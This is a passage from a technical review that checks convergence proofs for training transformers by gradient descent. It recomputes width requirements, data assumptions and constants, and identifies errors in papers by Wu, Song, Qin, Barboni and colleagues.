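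The first condition keeps the weights within their allowances. For example, the gradient with respect to the output weights is at most $\rho\bar V\|e\|$. If the loss decays at the stated rate, the sum of $\eta\|e\|$ over all steps is at most $4\|e(0)\|/\alpha^2$. The output weights therefore move at most $4\rho\bar V\|e(0)\|/\alpha^2$, which the first condition limits to half of $c_O$. The second condition does the same for $F$, which moves as all three attention matrices move. As in Du and colleagues' proof, the argument is an induction over steps, in which decay implies small movement and small movement implies further decay.

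The last line of the written proof uses only that the smallest singular value of $F$ stays above $\alpha/2$, which gives $1-\eta\alpha^2/4$, half the stated speed. Using the second condition recovers the stated rate. With the sum of $4\|e(0)\|/\alpha^2$, this condition limits the movement of $F$ to $\alpha/8$, so the smallest singular value stays above $7\alpha/8$, whose square exceeds $\alpha^2/2$.

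The proof for finite steps has a more serious problem. To choose $\eta$, it needs the gradient of the loss to change smoothly, and one lemma bounds the change in ReLU's derivative by the change in its input. This bound fails at ReLU's kink, which Du and colleagues handled by counting the units that might switch on or off. The lemma holds for smooth functions such as softplus. Gradient flow does not need the lemma, because the bounds on movement require only that ReLU itself changes continuously.

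Even where the step-size argument works, it guarantees only a slow decrease in loss. Under the paper's constants, $\eta\alpha^2$ is at most $1/n$, so the guaranteed reduction per step is at most a fraction $1/(2n)$ of the loss. For 100 examples, guaranteeing a hundredfold drop takes at least 920 steps, even with the largest possible $\alpha$. With the value of $\alpha$ that the paper proves, 10 tokens and the unspecified constant set to 1, the guarantee takes about 37 million steps.

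### Cubic, quadratic or linear width

The paper gives a different width for each of three settings. The table also includes the powers of $M$ and $d$ that the theorems omit, obtained by substituting the paper's bounds into the two conditions and dropping numerical constants and logarithms.

| Score scaling | Initialisation | Width stated | With $M$ and $d$ restored | $n=100$, $M=10$, $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
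| $1/\sqrt m$ | LeCun or He | $n^3$ | $n^3M^{13}/d$ | $10^{17}$ |
| $1/m$ | LeCun or He | $n^2$ | $n^2M^5d$ | $10^{11}$ |
| $1/m$ | NTK | $n$ | proof omits a factor of $1/m$ | none |

The abstract says that "quadratic overparameterization is sufficient" under He and LeCun initialisation. This matches the second row, which appears only in a remark and an appendix. The main theorem, for the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling of real transformers, requires cubic width. The copy by Wu and colleagues that carries the NeurIPS 2023 notice has the same abstract and theorem. The paper also presents quadratic width as an advantage over a three-layer fully connected ReLU network, for which the best comparable result is cubic. Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling both results are cubic, so the transformer has an advantage only under $1/m$ scaling, where a wide attention layer turns into plain averaging.

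Under $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the bracket in the second condition grows in proportion to $m$, because wider query and key matrices have larger norms and can change the scores more. The left side grows as $m^{3/2}$, so dividing by the bracket leaves a factor of $\sqrt m$. This factor must be at least of order $n^{3/2}$, which is why the required width is cubic in $n$. Under $1/m$ scaling, the bracket stays bounded and the first condition determines the required width.

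The proof does not establish that linear width is enough, because one of its bounds has the wrong scaling for NTK initialisation. The bound is $\alpha^2\ge m\lambda_0/4$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix of a single unit's activations. This is correct when $s=1$, but NTK initialisation multiplies every activation by $1/\sqrt m$, so the bound should be $\alpha^2\ge\lambda_0/4$. The paper uses this corrected form elsewhere, when it compares initialisations. With the correction, and with the proof's allowance of 1 for every weight matrix, the first condition requires $\alpha^2$ to be at least of order $nM^{5/2}$. No width satisfies this for tokens of unit length, because $\alpha^2$ is then at most about $M^2/2$. The conditions can be satisfied if the allowances grow as $\sqrt m$, in line with the norms of the matrices, but the required width is then of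 order $n^3$.

### What the data must look like

The paper makes three assumptions about the data. First, the tokens have bounded length. Second, the tokens of each sequence are linearly independent, so $M\le d$. The paper argues that adding a position vector to each token makes this assumption reasonable even when a word repeats. Third, two different examples are rarely similar. The paper measures similarity by $\langle X_i^\top X_i, X_j^\top X_j\rangle$, the sum of the squared inner products between every token of one sequence and every token of the other. The probability that this sum exceeds $t$ must be at most $\exp(-t^{\hat c})$ for some $\hat c>0$.

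These assumptions serve to bound $\lambda_0$ from below. For each example, take the attention layer's output at the first token before multiplying by $W_V$, a weighted average of the tokens, and stack these vectors into an $n\times d$ matrix $\Phi$. The proof expands ReLU in Hermite polynomials, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but keeps only the linear term, which gives

$$\lambda_0\ \ge\ \frac{v}{4}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Phi\Phi^\top),$$

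where $v$ is the variance of the entries of $W_V$. Gershgorin's theorem then bounds $\lambda_{\min}(\Phi\Phi^\top)$ below by a constant divided by $M$, provided that different examples are dissimilar enough.

But $\Phi$ has only $d$ columns, so $\Phi\Phi^\top$ has rank at most $d$, and with more than $d$ examples its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The theorem is therefore vacuous unless $n\le d$, a condition missing from its statement. This restriction is strong and close to Chatterjee's assumption of linearly independent inputs. Nguyen and colleagues avoided it by using higher Hermite terms, which should also help here, though with a smaller $\lambda_0$.

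The proof's restriction to the first token also has a gap. The proof drops the other tokens because it treats $FF^\top$ as a sum of matrices without negative eigenvalues. However, $F$ is a sum over tokens, so $FF^\top$ also contains cross terms, which can have negative eigenvalues. Suppose there are two examples and two units, the first token contributes $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ to $F$, and the second contributes $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. Each matrix has smallest singular value 1, but their sum is the all-ones matrix, which is singular.

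This cancellation cannot occur when all tokens of a sequence receive nearly the same attention weights, because they then contribute nearly the same features. This happens in the theorem's setting. With LeCun initialisation and tokens of unit length, each entry of a query or key has variance $1/d$, and a score scaled by $1/\sqrt m$ has standard deviation $1/d$ at any width. For $d=100$, the attention weights differ from $1/M$ by about 1%. The realistic scaling is therefore not enough to give realistic attention. The tokens also need a squared length of about $d$, and then the constant $C_x$, which the paper treats as independent of $d$, grows as $\sqrt d$.

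### The success probability

Theorem 1 holds with probability at least

$$1-8e^{-m/2}-\delta-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c}{M\,(n-1)^{\hat c}}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is a failure probability that one can choose and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Wu and colleagues say that the last term can be small if $\hat c$ is small. But $(n-1)^{-\hat c}$ never exceeds 1, so the term is never below $e^{-c/M}$. For $n=100$, $M=10$ and $c=1$, the guaranteed probability of success is

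- at most 9.5% as $\hat c$ approaches zero,
- about 1% for $\hat c=0.5$,
- about 0.1% for $\hat c=1$.

A larger $c$ would not fix the bound. For tokens of unit length, the proof requires the similarity of two examples to be below some $t < 1$, and the assumption allows this to fail with probability $\exp(-t^{\hat c})$, which is always above $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. That is the probability for one pair, but the proof requires all pairs to be dissimilar at once, and 100 examples form 4,950 pairs.

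The proof also requires the examples to be extremely dissimilar. With 100 examples of 10 unit tokens, $t$ is about $10^{-5}$. For random token vectors the similarity averages $M^2/d$, so reaching $10^{-5}$ would take vectors of dimension ten million. To test the assumption, Wu and colleagues drew 100 normalised sentences from the IMDb film reviews ten times and plotted how often the similarity exceeded $t$. The frequency fell roughly exponentially as $t$ increased, and embedded MNIST images behaved similarly. But the IMDb plot covers $t$ up to roughly 0.75, and the proof depends on the frequency near $10^{-5}$.

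Replacing the probabilistic assumption with the condition $\lambda_{\min}(\Phi\Phi^\top)>0$ on the data would be cleaner, and this condition can be checked for a given data set and initialisation. Only the initial weights would then be random, and the terms for them are harmless.

### The limiting kernel and an impossible bound

Under $1/m$ scaling the attention weights become uniform at infinite width. Let $\phi_i$ be the average of the tokens in example $i$. For NTK initialisation, Lemma 1 of the paper gives the limiting Gram matrix

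$$K^\infty_{ij}=M^2\,\mathbb E_w\big[\max(0,w\cdot\phi_i)\max(0,w\cdot\phi_j)\big]+M^2\,(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)\,P\big(w\cdot\phi_i>0,\ w\cdot\phi_j>0\big),$$

where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the value matrix. Apart from the factor $M^2$, this is the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network that receives the average token as its input, with both layers trained.

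Results on two-layer networks therefore apply directly. The second term is, up to scaling, the matrix that Du and colleagues studied, so $\lambda_{\min}(K^\infty)>0$ whenever no two average tokens are parallel, even if $n$ is much larger than $d$. The bound through $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is thus pessimistic for the limiting kernel.

Lemma 19 makes a much stronger claim, that $\lambda_{\min}(K^\infty)$ is at least of order $n/d$ when $n$ is at least of order $d^4$. This contradicts the upper bound given by the average diagonal entry. The diagonal entries are $M^2\|\phi_i\|^2$, which is at most $M^2$ for tokens of unit length. For example, with $d=10$, $M=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the lemma's lower bound is of order 1,000, but the upper bound is 100. No choice of constants removes the contradiction for large $d$, because $n/d$ is at least of order $d^3$, while the upper bound is at most $d^2$ since $M\le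 d$.

The proof wrongly replaces the smallest eigenvalue of the $n\times n$ matrix $\Phi\Phi^\top$ with that of the $d\times d$ matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but when $n>d$ the first also has $n-d$ zero eigenvalues. A bound of order $n/d$ is a sensible estimate for the $d$ largest eigenvalues, which govern early progress, but it doesn't describe the slowest direction. The paper also uses this $n/d$ estimate to compare the speed of the three initialisations and to explain why linear width should be enough.

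Its conclusion that LeCun and He initialisation converge faster than NTK initialisation doesn't depend on that factor. At equal step size, $\alpha^2$ is larger under LeCun and He initialisation by a factor of about $m/d$, because the activations are not divided by $\sqrt m$. But the largest eigenvalue also grows, which reduces the largest stable step, and the paper acknowledges that NTK initialisation allows larger steps. Much of the advantage therefore comes from rescaling training time.

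### Training runs on synthetic data and MNIST

For the synthetic test, Wu and colleagues drew 100 inputs, each with 10 tokens of dimension $d=100$, and 100 labels, all standard Gaussian. They trained the network for 400 passes at a step size of 1, with LeCun initialisation and $1/\sqrt m$ scaling. This data set is at the boundary $n=d$. Its tokens have squared length near $d$, so the attention scores have standard deviation near 1 and the attention is not uniform.

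Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 4,000 converged at a linear rate, but the network of width 10 did not. That network has 3,010 parameters for 100 outputs, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the failure. Its matrix $FF^\top$ has rank at most 10, which fits the emphasis on the output weights. The widths that worked are far below any in the table above. The step size was also far above the proposition's limit, which is below $10^{-7}$ for this data.

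They also tracked the Gram matrix during training, using one minus the cosine of the angle between two matrices as the distance. The kernel changed rapidly at first and then stayed roughly constant, and it was more stable in wider networks. The weights changed little after about 50 passes, while the loss continued to fall. This distance ignores scale, so it would be zero if every entry of the kernel doubled. The early drift is consistent with the proposition, which requires the smallest singular value of $F$ to stay large but allows the kernel to change. However, it contradicts the simpler picture in which the initial kernel determines the whole loss curve. The paper proves that second derivatives of the output are of order $1/\sqrt m$, and hence that the kernel is stable at large width, but only for $1/m$ scaling and, to keep the algebra short, for tokens that are single numbers.

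A second synthetic test used plain vectors of 100 numbers as input, under $1/m$ scaling. When each vector is a single token of length 100, the network trains well, about like a two-layer network of the same width, because the softmax of a single score is always 1 and attention has no effect. Training fails when each vector is split into 100 tokens of one number each. The average token is then a single number, so the limiting Gram matrix has rank at most 2, with one dimension for positive averages and one for negative averages, and cannot fit 100 arbitrary labels.

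They trained a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens, on the MNIST handwritten digits. It had one layer, one head and $d=64$. They used stochastic gradient descent with step size 0.1 and momentum 0.9, over 50 passes and three runs. At width 16, the $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$ scalings converged similarly. The $1/m$ scaling was slower at width 1,024 and extremely slow at 16,384. It shrinks the scores by a factor of $\sqrt m$ relative to the other scaling, which is 4, 32 and 128 at these widths. The $1/\sqrt m$ scaling also gave higher test accuracy and was faster in a regression task on the digits 0 and 1.

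These runs support the practical preference for $1/\sqrt m$, but the theorems don't cover them because MNIST's 60,000 training images far exceed $d=64$ and also exceed the largest width. The theorems also don't prove that $1/\sqrt m$ is faster, because their lower bound on $\alpha^2$ is the same for both scalings. It could still be faster because uneven attention weights have a larger sum of squares than uniform ones, which can raise the true $\alpha$ above the bound. In the MNIST runs with $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the attention weights looked very different after training, so attention learned something that a nearly fixed kernel would not capture.

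### Softmax against Gaussian attention

Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers*, asked which of the attention matrices does the work. Their layer has $H$ heads and $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, and it outputs one number for every token, so $n$ sequences give $nM$ outputs. The layer has no ReLU, and its output weights $w_O$ stay fixed. They compare the softmax with Gaussian attention, in which the weight of token $j$ for token $k$ depends on the distance between query and key:

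$$S_{kj}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|q_k-k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt m}\Big).$$

These weights lie between 0 and 1, but a row of them need not add up to 1.

If gradient descent trains only the value matrices, the output is linear in the parameters and the loss is convex. Let $B$ be the $nM\times Hd$ matrix of every head's weighted averages of the tokens. Gradient descent then converges to zero loss at a linear rate if $B$ has full row rank, which requires $Hd\ge nM$. This condition is restrictive. The two-head model with $d=64$ in the paper's experiments could fit 128 outputs this way, about a paragraph of text. With GPT-3's dimensions, 96 heads and token vectors of length 12,288, one layer could fit about 1.2 million outputs, roughly ten novels. The rate in the theorem is $\|w_O\|^2\sigma_{\min}(B)^2$. With several heads, a direct calculation replaces $\|w_O\|^2$ with the smallest squared norm of any one head's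 output weights, since a head with zero output weights contributes nothing.

Their second theorem covers training queries, keys and values together, and obtains the same kind of rate, again from the value matrices alone. It also requires the initial error to be small compared with a product of matrix norms. This condition can be met either by starting near a solution or by making $w_O$ large and the value matrices small. The second option leaves the initial output unchanged but makes it so sensitive to the value matrices that tiny changes to them fit the data, much as the enlarged output weights do in the theorem of Bombari and colleagues. For 100 sequences of 10 unit tokens, one head and all other norms equal to 1, the condition requires $\|w_O\|$ to be about $10^{14}$. A corollary adds fully connected layers on top, with widths that never increase, and states that gradient descent converges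 from some initialisation.

The comparison between the two kinds of attention comes from training the queries alone. Take one head, and let $g_j$ be the number that token $j$ contributes after the value matrix and output weights, so that the output for token $k$ is $\sum_j S_{kj}g_j$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of token $j$ for token $k$ is

$$e_k S_{kj}\,g_j\ \text{ (Gaussian)},\qquad e_k S_{kj}\Big(g_j-\sum_p S_{kp}g_p\Big)\ \text{ (softmax)}.$$

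In the Gaussian case, if every $g_j$ is nonzero, the gradient vanishes only when the error does. If changing the queries can also adjust all the scores independently, which requires $dm\ge nM^2$, the PL inequality holds and the loss converges to zero from a sufficiently good start. In the softmax case, the gradient also vanishes when all the $g_j$ are equal, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss keeps falling until the gradient is small.

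Song and colleagues illustrate this with one sequence of two tokens and $g=(3,3)$. A weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3, so the softmax layer outputs 3 for both tokens whatever the queries are. For any other targets, the loss is positive but its gradient with respect to the queries is zero. Song and colleagues call such cases suboptimal local solutions, although no choice of queries would lower the loss in this example. With fixed values, softmax attention cannot produce an output outside the range of the $g_j$. Gaussian attention can output any number between 0 and 6 here. It cannot reach targets such as 7 or $-1$, but the condition of a small initial error rules them out.

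Training the value matrix as well usually removes the obstacle, but not always. Suppose the attention weights are also uniform and the targets are 4 and 2, so the errors are $-1$ and $1$. Both tokens receive the same average, so no change to the values alone can raise one output and lower the other. The gradient is zero with respect to all three matrices, although other weights fit the targets exactly. Small joint changes to attention and values reduce the loss, so the point is a saddle. Song and colleagues' second theorem does not cover this point, because $B$ lacks full rank there.

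The Gaussian guarantee has its own weakness, which lies in the proof. The rate contains the square of a lower bound on the attention weights, and that bound is

$$\exp\!\big(-\tfrac94\|X\|_F^2(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2)\big),$$

where $\|X\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all tokens in the data set. For 100 sequences of 10 unit tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, it is about $10^{-1954}$. Any single weight depends on only two tokens, and the proof's previous line gives a lower bound of 0.75 at $m=128$. Keeping that line would make the rate usable. The requirement $dm\ge nM^2$ is harder to avoid. With $d=64$ and $m=128$, it allows a single sequence of at most 90 tokens.

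The experiments used two-layer models with these dimensions and two heads on two tasks: classifying IMDb reviews, and Pathfinder, in which a model judges from an image whether a path connects two points. Song and colleagues compared Gaussian and softmax attention at the same size and learning rate, repeating each run ten times. Gaussian attention learned faster and reached higher test accuracy on both tasks. On Pathfinder the softmax runs varied much more. Late in training, the worst softmax run had an accuracy of about 0.58 and the worst Gaussian run 0.62, while guessing gives 0.5. Part of the gap may reflect how well the shared learning rate suited each kind of attention. The experiments also trained every parameter and measured test performance, while the theorem concerns the training loss when only the queries are trained.

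A second experiment trained a softmax model for 8,000 steps, continued training for 500 steps with either softmax or Gaussian attention, and then plotted the loss over a grid of changes to the first layer's query and key matrices. The Gaussian surface looked flatter and less rugged than the softmax one. However, the plots cover only two of many thousands of directions, and a flat surface can also mean that the loss barely responds to the queries and keys.

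## Residual connections and unlimited depth

Unlike the one-layer proofs of Wu and colleagues and of Song and colleagues, the proof by Qin and colleagues includes residual connections. It covers the one-layer block described earlier, with a feed-forward part of width $d_1$ and $V$ outputs per token, when gradient descent trains all six weight matrices on the squared loss.

### A rate from the feed-forward layer

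Write $Z_p=\mathrm{Attn}(X_p)+X_p$ for the attention layer's output on sequence $p$, residual connection included. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of feed-forward activations, with one row for each of the $nM$ training tokens and $d_1$ columns. Theorem 1 of the paper sets

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{\min}(W_U)^2\,\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)^2}{16},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value at the start of training. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough and the initialisation is "proper", each step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\alpha$.

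The proof keeps only the gradient with respect to $W_2$, the second feed-forward matrix. This gradient is $\Phi^\top E\,W_U^\top$, where $E$ is the prediction error arranged as an $nM\times V$ matrix. Its norm is at least $\sigma_{\min}(\Phi)\,\sigma_{\min}(W_U)\,\|E\|$, and this bound is a PL inequality. The 16 appears because the proof allows each singular value to halve during training.

That lower bound holds only if neither multiplication can send a nonzero error to zero. A short calculation shows that this requires $d_1\ge nM$ and $V\le d$. The first condition means there must be at least as many feed-forward units as training tokens. The second fails for ordinary language models such as GPT-2 small, which has $d=768$ and a vocabulary of about 50,000. The second condition also conflicts with the paper's own estimate of $\alpha$, which assumes $V\ge4d$.

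The theorem fails as stated when $nM$ and $V$ both exceed $d$. The network's output is an $nM\times d$ matrix $G$ times the $d\times V$ matrix $W_U$, so in that case there is a nonzero vector $u$ orthogonal to every column of $G$ and a nonzero vector $v$ with $W_Uv=0$. If the error is proportional to $uv^\top$, the loss has zero gradient with respect to all six matrices, however small the error is. The theorem still holds for tasks with few outputs per token, or if one drops the unembedding matrix, as Qin and colleagues allow.

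The step-size argument also has a gap. The proof bounds the initial loss by the squared change in the output during a single step, which cannot hold for small steps. Gradient flow avoids the problem, and a smooth activation function should fix it too.

### Why adding the input back helps

With Gaussian initial weights, Qin and colleagues trace the rate back to the attention layer. The smallest singular value of $\Phi$ depends on that of $Z_p$, and the largest safe step shrinks as $\|Z_p\|$ grows. With everything else fixed, they find that the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to

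$$\frac{\min_p\sigma_{\min}(Z_p)^2}{\max_p\|Z_p\|}.$$

Suppose the attention layer averages its tokens uniformly. Every row of $\mathrm{Attn}(X)$ is then the same vector, so the matrix has rank one. Take two tokens, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let $W_V$ be the identity. Without the residual connection,

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1 and 0, and the guaranteed progress is zero. Adding the input gives

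$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 2 and 1. The ratio rises from 0 to 0.5.

The sum usually has full rank when $X$ does, but not always, contrary to what Qin and colleagues state. If $W_V$ is minus the identity, the layer subtracts the average from each token, the two rows become $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, and the rank drops back to one. Such a cancellation has probability zero if $W_V$ is random Gaussian and there are no more tokens than dimensions. A residual connection also cannot separate two identical tokens, since both start from the same vector and receive the same average.

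The paper takes uniform averaging from an earlier result for very long queries and keys. As shown in the infinite-width calculations, uniform averaging requires the initial query and key weights to shrink as the queries and keys get longer.

The argument also treats each sequence separately, while $\Phi$ stacks all of them. To get from single sequences to $\Phi$, the paper subtracts the overlaps between sequences and then concentrates on the leading term. For ReLU the overlaps are large because activations are never negative. If all the tokens are orthogonal and of equal length, each sequence contributes a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.34 (in units of $d_1$ times the variance of a weight's output), and the overlap between two sequences of $M$ tokens has norm $M/(2\pi)$. With three tokens per sequence the overlap is 0.48, so the bound is negative for a data set of two sequences. The true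 smallest singular value of $\Phi$ can still be positive, and one can compute it for a given network.

### What "proper initialisation" leaves unproved

Theorem 1 holds if the initial loss is below a list of thresholds, one for each quantity that must stay near its start. Consider the threshold that protects the first feed-forward matrix, for 100 sequences, with every norm and singular value in it equal to 1. The total loss must start below about $10^{-7}$. The thresholds for the query and key matrices are stricter still. (As printed, the thresholds also tighten as the step size shrinks. Summing the geometric series exactly removes that effect, and the figure of $10^{-7}$ uses the exact sum.)

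Qin and colleagues describe their result as local convergence and leave initialisation out of its scope, so they do not show that any standard random initialisation meets the condition. Enlarging the output weights, as Song and colleagues can, does not directly help here because the residual connection passes the input straight to $W_U$, so a larger $W_U$ increases both the initial output and its sensitivity.

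The experiments test the role of the residual connection without testing this condition. On the Jena Climate data, a weather record with many variables, Qin and colleagues trained one-layer models in which a coefficient $\beta$ multiplies both residual connections:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min\sigma_{\min}(Z)^2/\max\lVert Z\rVert$ at the start | $7.7\times10^{-14}$ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

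Larger $\beta$ gave faster convergence, in the order the ratio predicts. The jump from $\beta = 0$ to $0.25$ fits the rank argument well. The rest of the row is less informative because the ratio, unlike a condition number, doubles when $Z$ doubles. Between $0.25$ and $0.75$, the ratio grows in exact proportion to $\beta$, as it would if the input dominated $Z$ and only its scale increased. Part of the speed-up may therefore resemble the effect of a higher learning rate.

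A second experiment used pretrained GPT-2 small, cut down to its first 2, 6 or 10 layers and trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, with and without residual connections. The models with residual connections reached lower training error, and the gap grew with the number of layers. But GPT-2 was pretrained with residual connections, so removing the connections worsens the starting point as well as changing the architecture.

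### Depth as time, heads as a distribution

A residual connection makes each layer a correction to what came before, and this allows theorists to take the number of layers to infinity. Suppose a network has $B$ layers and scales each layer's update by $1/B$. A token $x$ then moves a short distance at each layer, as in a simulation of a moving object with $B$ time steps. As $B$ grows, its path approaches the solution of

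$$\frac{dx}{ds}=F_s(x),$$

where the depth $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and $F_s$ is the attention update at that depth. The tokens of a sequence move together, since each update depends on where all the others are.

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, combine the infinite-depth limit with a limit of infinitely many heads. Each layer outputs the average of its heads. Each head is a point in the space of possible weights, so infinitely many heads form a probability distribution over that space. During training, each head follows its own gradient and stays at its own depth. They prove that this gradient flow exists and is unique if the initial value matrices are bounded.

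The training set has $n$ examples, each consisting of a context (a collection of tokens) and one query token. The loss compares the query token's position at depth 1 with a target and averages the result over the examples.

### A small initial loss in place of a large width

The convergence theorem again relies on the value matrices alone. For token $i$, head $h$ computes an attention-weighted average of the tokens in its sequence, $\bar x_h(i)$. At each depth the value matrices give the kernel

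$$k_{ij}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bar x_h(i)\cdot\bar x_h(j).$$

It covers every token of every sequence, because later layers let each token influence the query token's final position. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of this kernel, averaged over depth at the start of training. (Barboni and colleagues measure vectors by a norm that makes it smaller than the usual eigenvalue by at most a factor of the sequence length.) Theorem 4 states that if

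$$L(0)<C\,\frac{\lambda_0^3}{n^3},\qquad\text{then}\qquad L(t)\le e^{-C\lambda_0t/n}\,L(0)$$

for all times $t$, where $C$ depends only on a bound on the average squared size of the initial weights.

The cube comes from the same loop as in the two-layer proof. Ignore constants.

1. Moving the heads a distance $r$ lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most $nr$, so it stays above $\lambda_0/2$ if $r$ is at most about $\lambda_0/n$.
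2. Within that distance the loss satisfies a PL inequality with constant $\lambda_0/n$.
3. The flow therefore travels at most about $\sqrt{L(0)}/\sqrt{\lambda_0/n}$.
4. This stays within the allowed distance if $L(0)\le(\lambda_0/n)^2\cdot(\lambda_0/n)$.

In Du and colleagues' proof, extra width closes this loop because each weight has to move less. Here each head supplies a share $1/H$ of the output, so the heads need to move about as far however many there are, and the proof requires a small initial loss instead. Although this scaling allows feature learning in general, the theorem covers only runs in which the distribution of heads hardly moves.

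For 100 examples, $\lambda_0=0.1$ and $C=1$, the loss must start below $10^{-9}$. A hundredfold reduction then takes about 4,600 units of time.

The paper's examples of positive kernels start with every value matrix at zero, following an existing initialisation method called FixUp. No layer then changes any token, so the initial loss is half the mean squared distance between each query token and its target. In the example, the typical distance must be below about $4.5\times10^{-5}$. The inputs must therefore almost equal their targets before training begins, and training corrects the small remaining error. A larger kernel cannot remove this requirement, since $\lambda_0$ is at most 1 for tokens of length at most 1.

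Barboni and colleagues also prove a version with no condition on the initial loss. It assumes that throughout training the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed level and the weights stay bounded. One can check this assumption numerically during a run but cannot know beforehand whether it will hold.

### When two sequences look alike to attention

The theorem also needs $\lambda_0>0$, and the most original part of the paper works out when this happens. For a sequence with $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, define

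$$g(\xi)=\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{l=1}^{T}e^{\xi\cdot y_l}\Big).$$

This is a log-sum-exp function. Its gradient at $\xi$ is the softmax-weighted average of the tokens, with weights proportional to $e^{\xi\cdot y_l}$, which is what a head retrieves from the sequence when its query vector is $\xi$. The condition for a positive kernel is that no linear combination of the sequences' functions $g$, with coefficients not all zero, is affine (linear plus a constant).

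The problem can arise with two sequences of one-dimensional tokens, one containing 0, 1 and 2 and the other containing 1, 2 and 3. If the first sequence's function is $g(\xi)$, the second's is $g(\xi)+\xi$, because its tokens are shifted by 1. The difference between the two functions is affine, and a head always retrieves exactly 1 more from the second sequence than from the first.

Now suppose training must raise the output for token 1 and lower it for token 2 in the first sequence, and do the opposite in the second. Each head's query for token 1 is the same in both sequences, as is its query for token 2. The extra 1 cancels in the difference between the two tokens' outputs, so any small change in a value matrix shifts this difference by the same amount in both sequences. Training must shift it in opposite directions, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Training the queries does not help,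 since a constant shift does not change how the retrieved value responds to the query.

If the sequences are instead $(-1,1)$ and $(-2,2)$, their functions are $\log\cosh\xi$ and $\log\cosh2\xi$. The $\xi^2$ and $\xi^4$ terms of their Taylor series cannot both cancel in a nontrivial linear combination, so no such combination is affine and the kernel is positive.

Barboni and colleagues list other failures. A sequence with a single token always fails, because every query retrieves the same thing. A set of three sequences fails if the third consists of all sums of a token from the first and a token from the second. By the same condition, two examples with the same context and different queries give $\lambda_0=0$, unless one merges them.

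Tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution provably satisfy the log-sum-exp condition with probability 1. The proof uses a simpler sufficient condition, that no difference between two tokens of one sequence equals a difference between two tokens of another. Text violates the simpler condition as soon as two sequences share two words that have the same vectors in both. This alone does not make the kernel singular, since sequences can share two tokens and still satisfy the log-sum-exp condition, as $(0,1)$ and $(0,1,3)$ do. A proof for text would have to check the log-sum-exp condition directly.

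A positive eigenvalue can also be extremely small. The framework allows sequences with infinitely many tokens, but the theorem does not apply to them. Infinitely many tokens in a bounded region include pairs that are arbitrarily close together, and a head retrieves nearly the same average for both tokens in such a pair. Taking the difference between the two as a test vector gives a kernel value that tends to zero, so $\lambda_0=0$ even when the log-sum-exp condition holds. For finitely many tokens, the eigenvalue falls at least as fast as the square of the smallest distance between tokens in a sequence, whereas in the two-layer ReLU network it fell only in proportion to the distance.

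### How the model differs from a transformer

One of the two changes Barboni and colleagues make to the attention layer is to fix the key matrix to the identity, mainly for technical reasons. The layer can still represent the same functions, because any trained key matrix can be absorbed into the queries. However, gradient descent on separate query and key matrices would follow a different path.

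They also add a bias vector to the query, which matters more. Without it, a token $x$ produces the query $W_Qx$, and in the sequence $(-1,1)$ each head retrieves $\tanh(W_Q)$ for the token 1 and $\tanh(-W_Q)$ for the token $-1$. These always sum to zero, so no small change to the value matrices could raise both outputs together, and the kernel would be singular. With a nonzero bias $b$, the two values are $\tanh(b+W_Q)$ and $\tanh(b-W_Q)$, which no longer sum to zero.

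The network has only attention layers, without feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. The attention is not causal, so every token attends to the whole context, whereas tokens in a language model cannot attend to later ones. Each head keeps the full dimension $d$ as the number of heads grows. In practice $d$ usually grows with the number of heads, and Barboni and colleagues leave that case open, along with causal attention.

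### How many tokens a layer's heads can separate

With finitely many heads, this kernel has the same limit as Song and colleagues' condition for training the value matrices alone, $Hd\ge nM$. Concatenating the $H$ averages for a token gives a vector of length $Hd$, and $k_{ij}$ is $1/H$ times the inner product of two such vectors, so the kernel's rank is at most $Hd$ at any depth. If the training set has more than $Hd$ tokens, the smallest eigenvalue is zero at every depth, and its average $\lambda_0$ stays zero however many layers are added.

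For GPT-2 small, with $H=12$ heads and $d=768$, the limit of $Hd$ is 9,216 tokens, or several thousand words. For GPT-3, the limit is the 1.2 million tokens calculated earlier, far fewer than the roughly 300 billion GPT-3 trained on. Counting the query weights and biases as well roughly doubles the limit, to $H(2d+1)$ tokens.

Part of this restriction comes from the proof, which requires each layer to handle the worst possible error signal alone. Starting with zero value matrices is less restrictive. No layer then moves any token, so the error signal is the same at every depth and is nonzero only on the $n$ query tokens. The gradient depends on a kernel over those $n$ tokens that pools the heads of all $B$ layers, and this kernel can have full rank if $BHd\ge n$. By continuity, a PL inequality also holds near that starting point. For GPT-3's 96 layers, the pooled limit is about 113 million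 predictions. This is still more than 2,000 times too few, because a language model predicts a word at nearly every position in its training text.

### Convergence without a nearly fixed kernel

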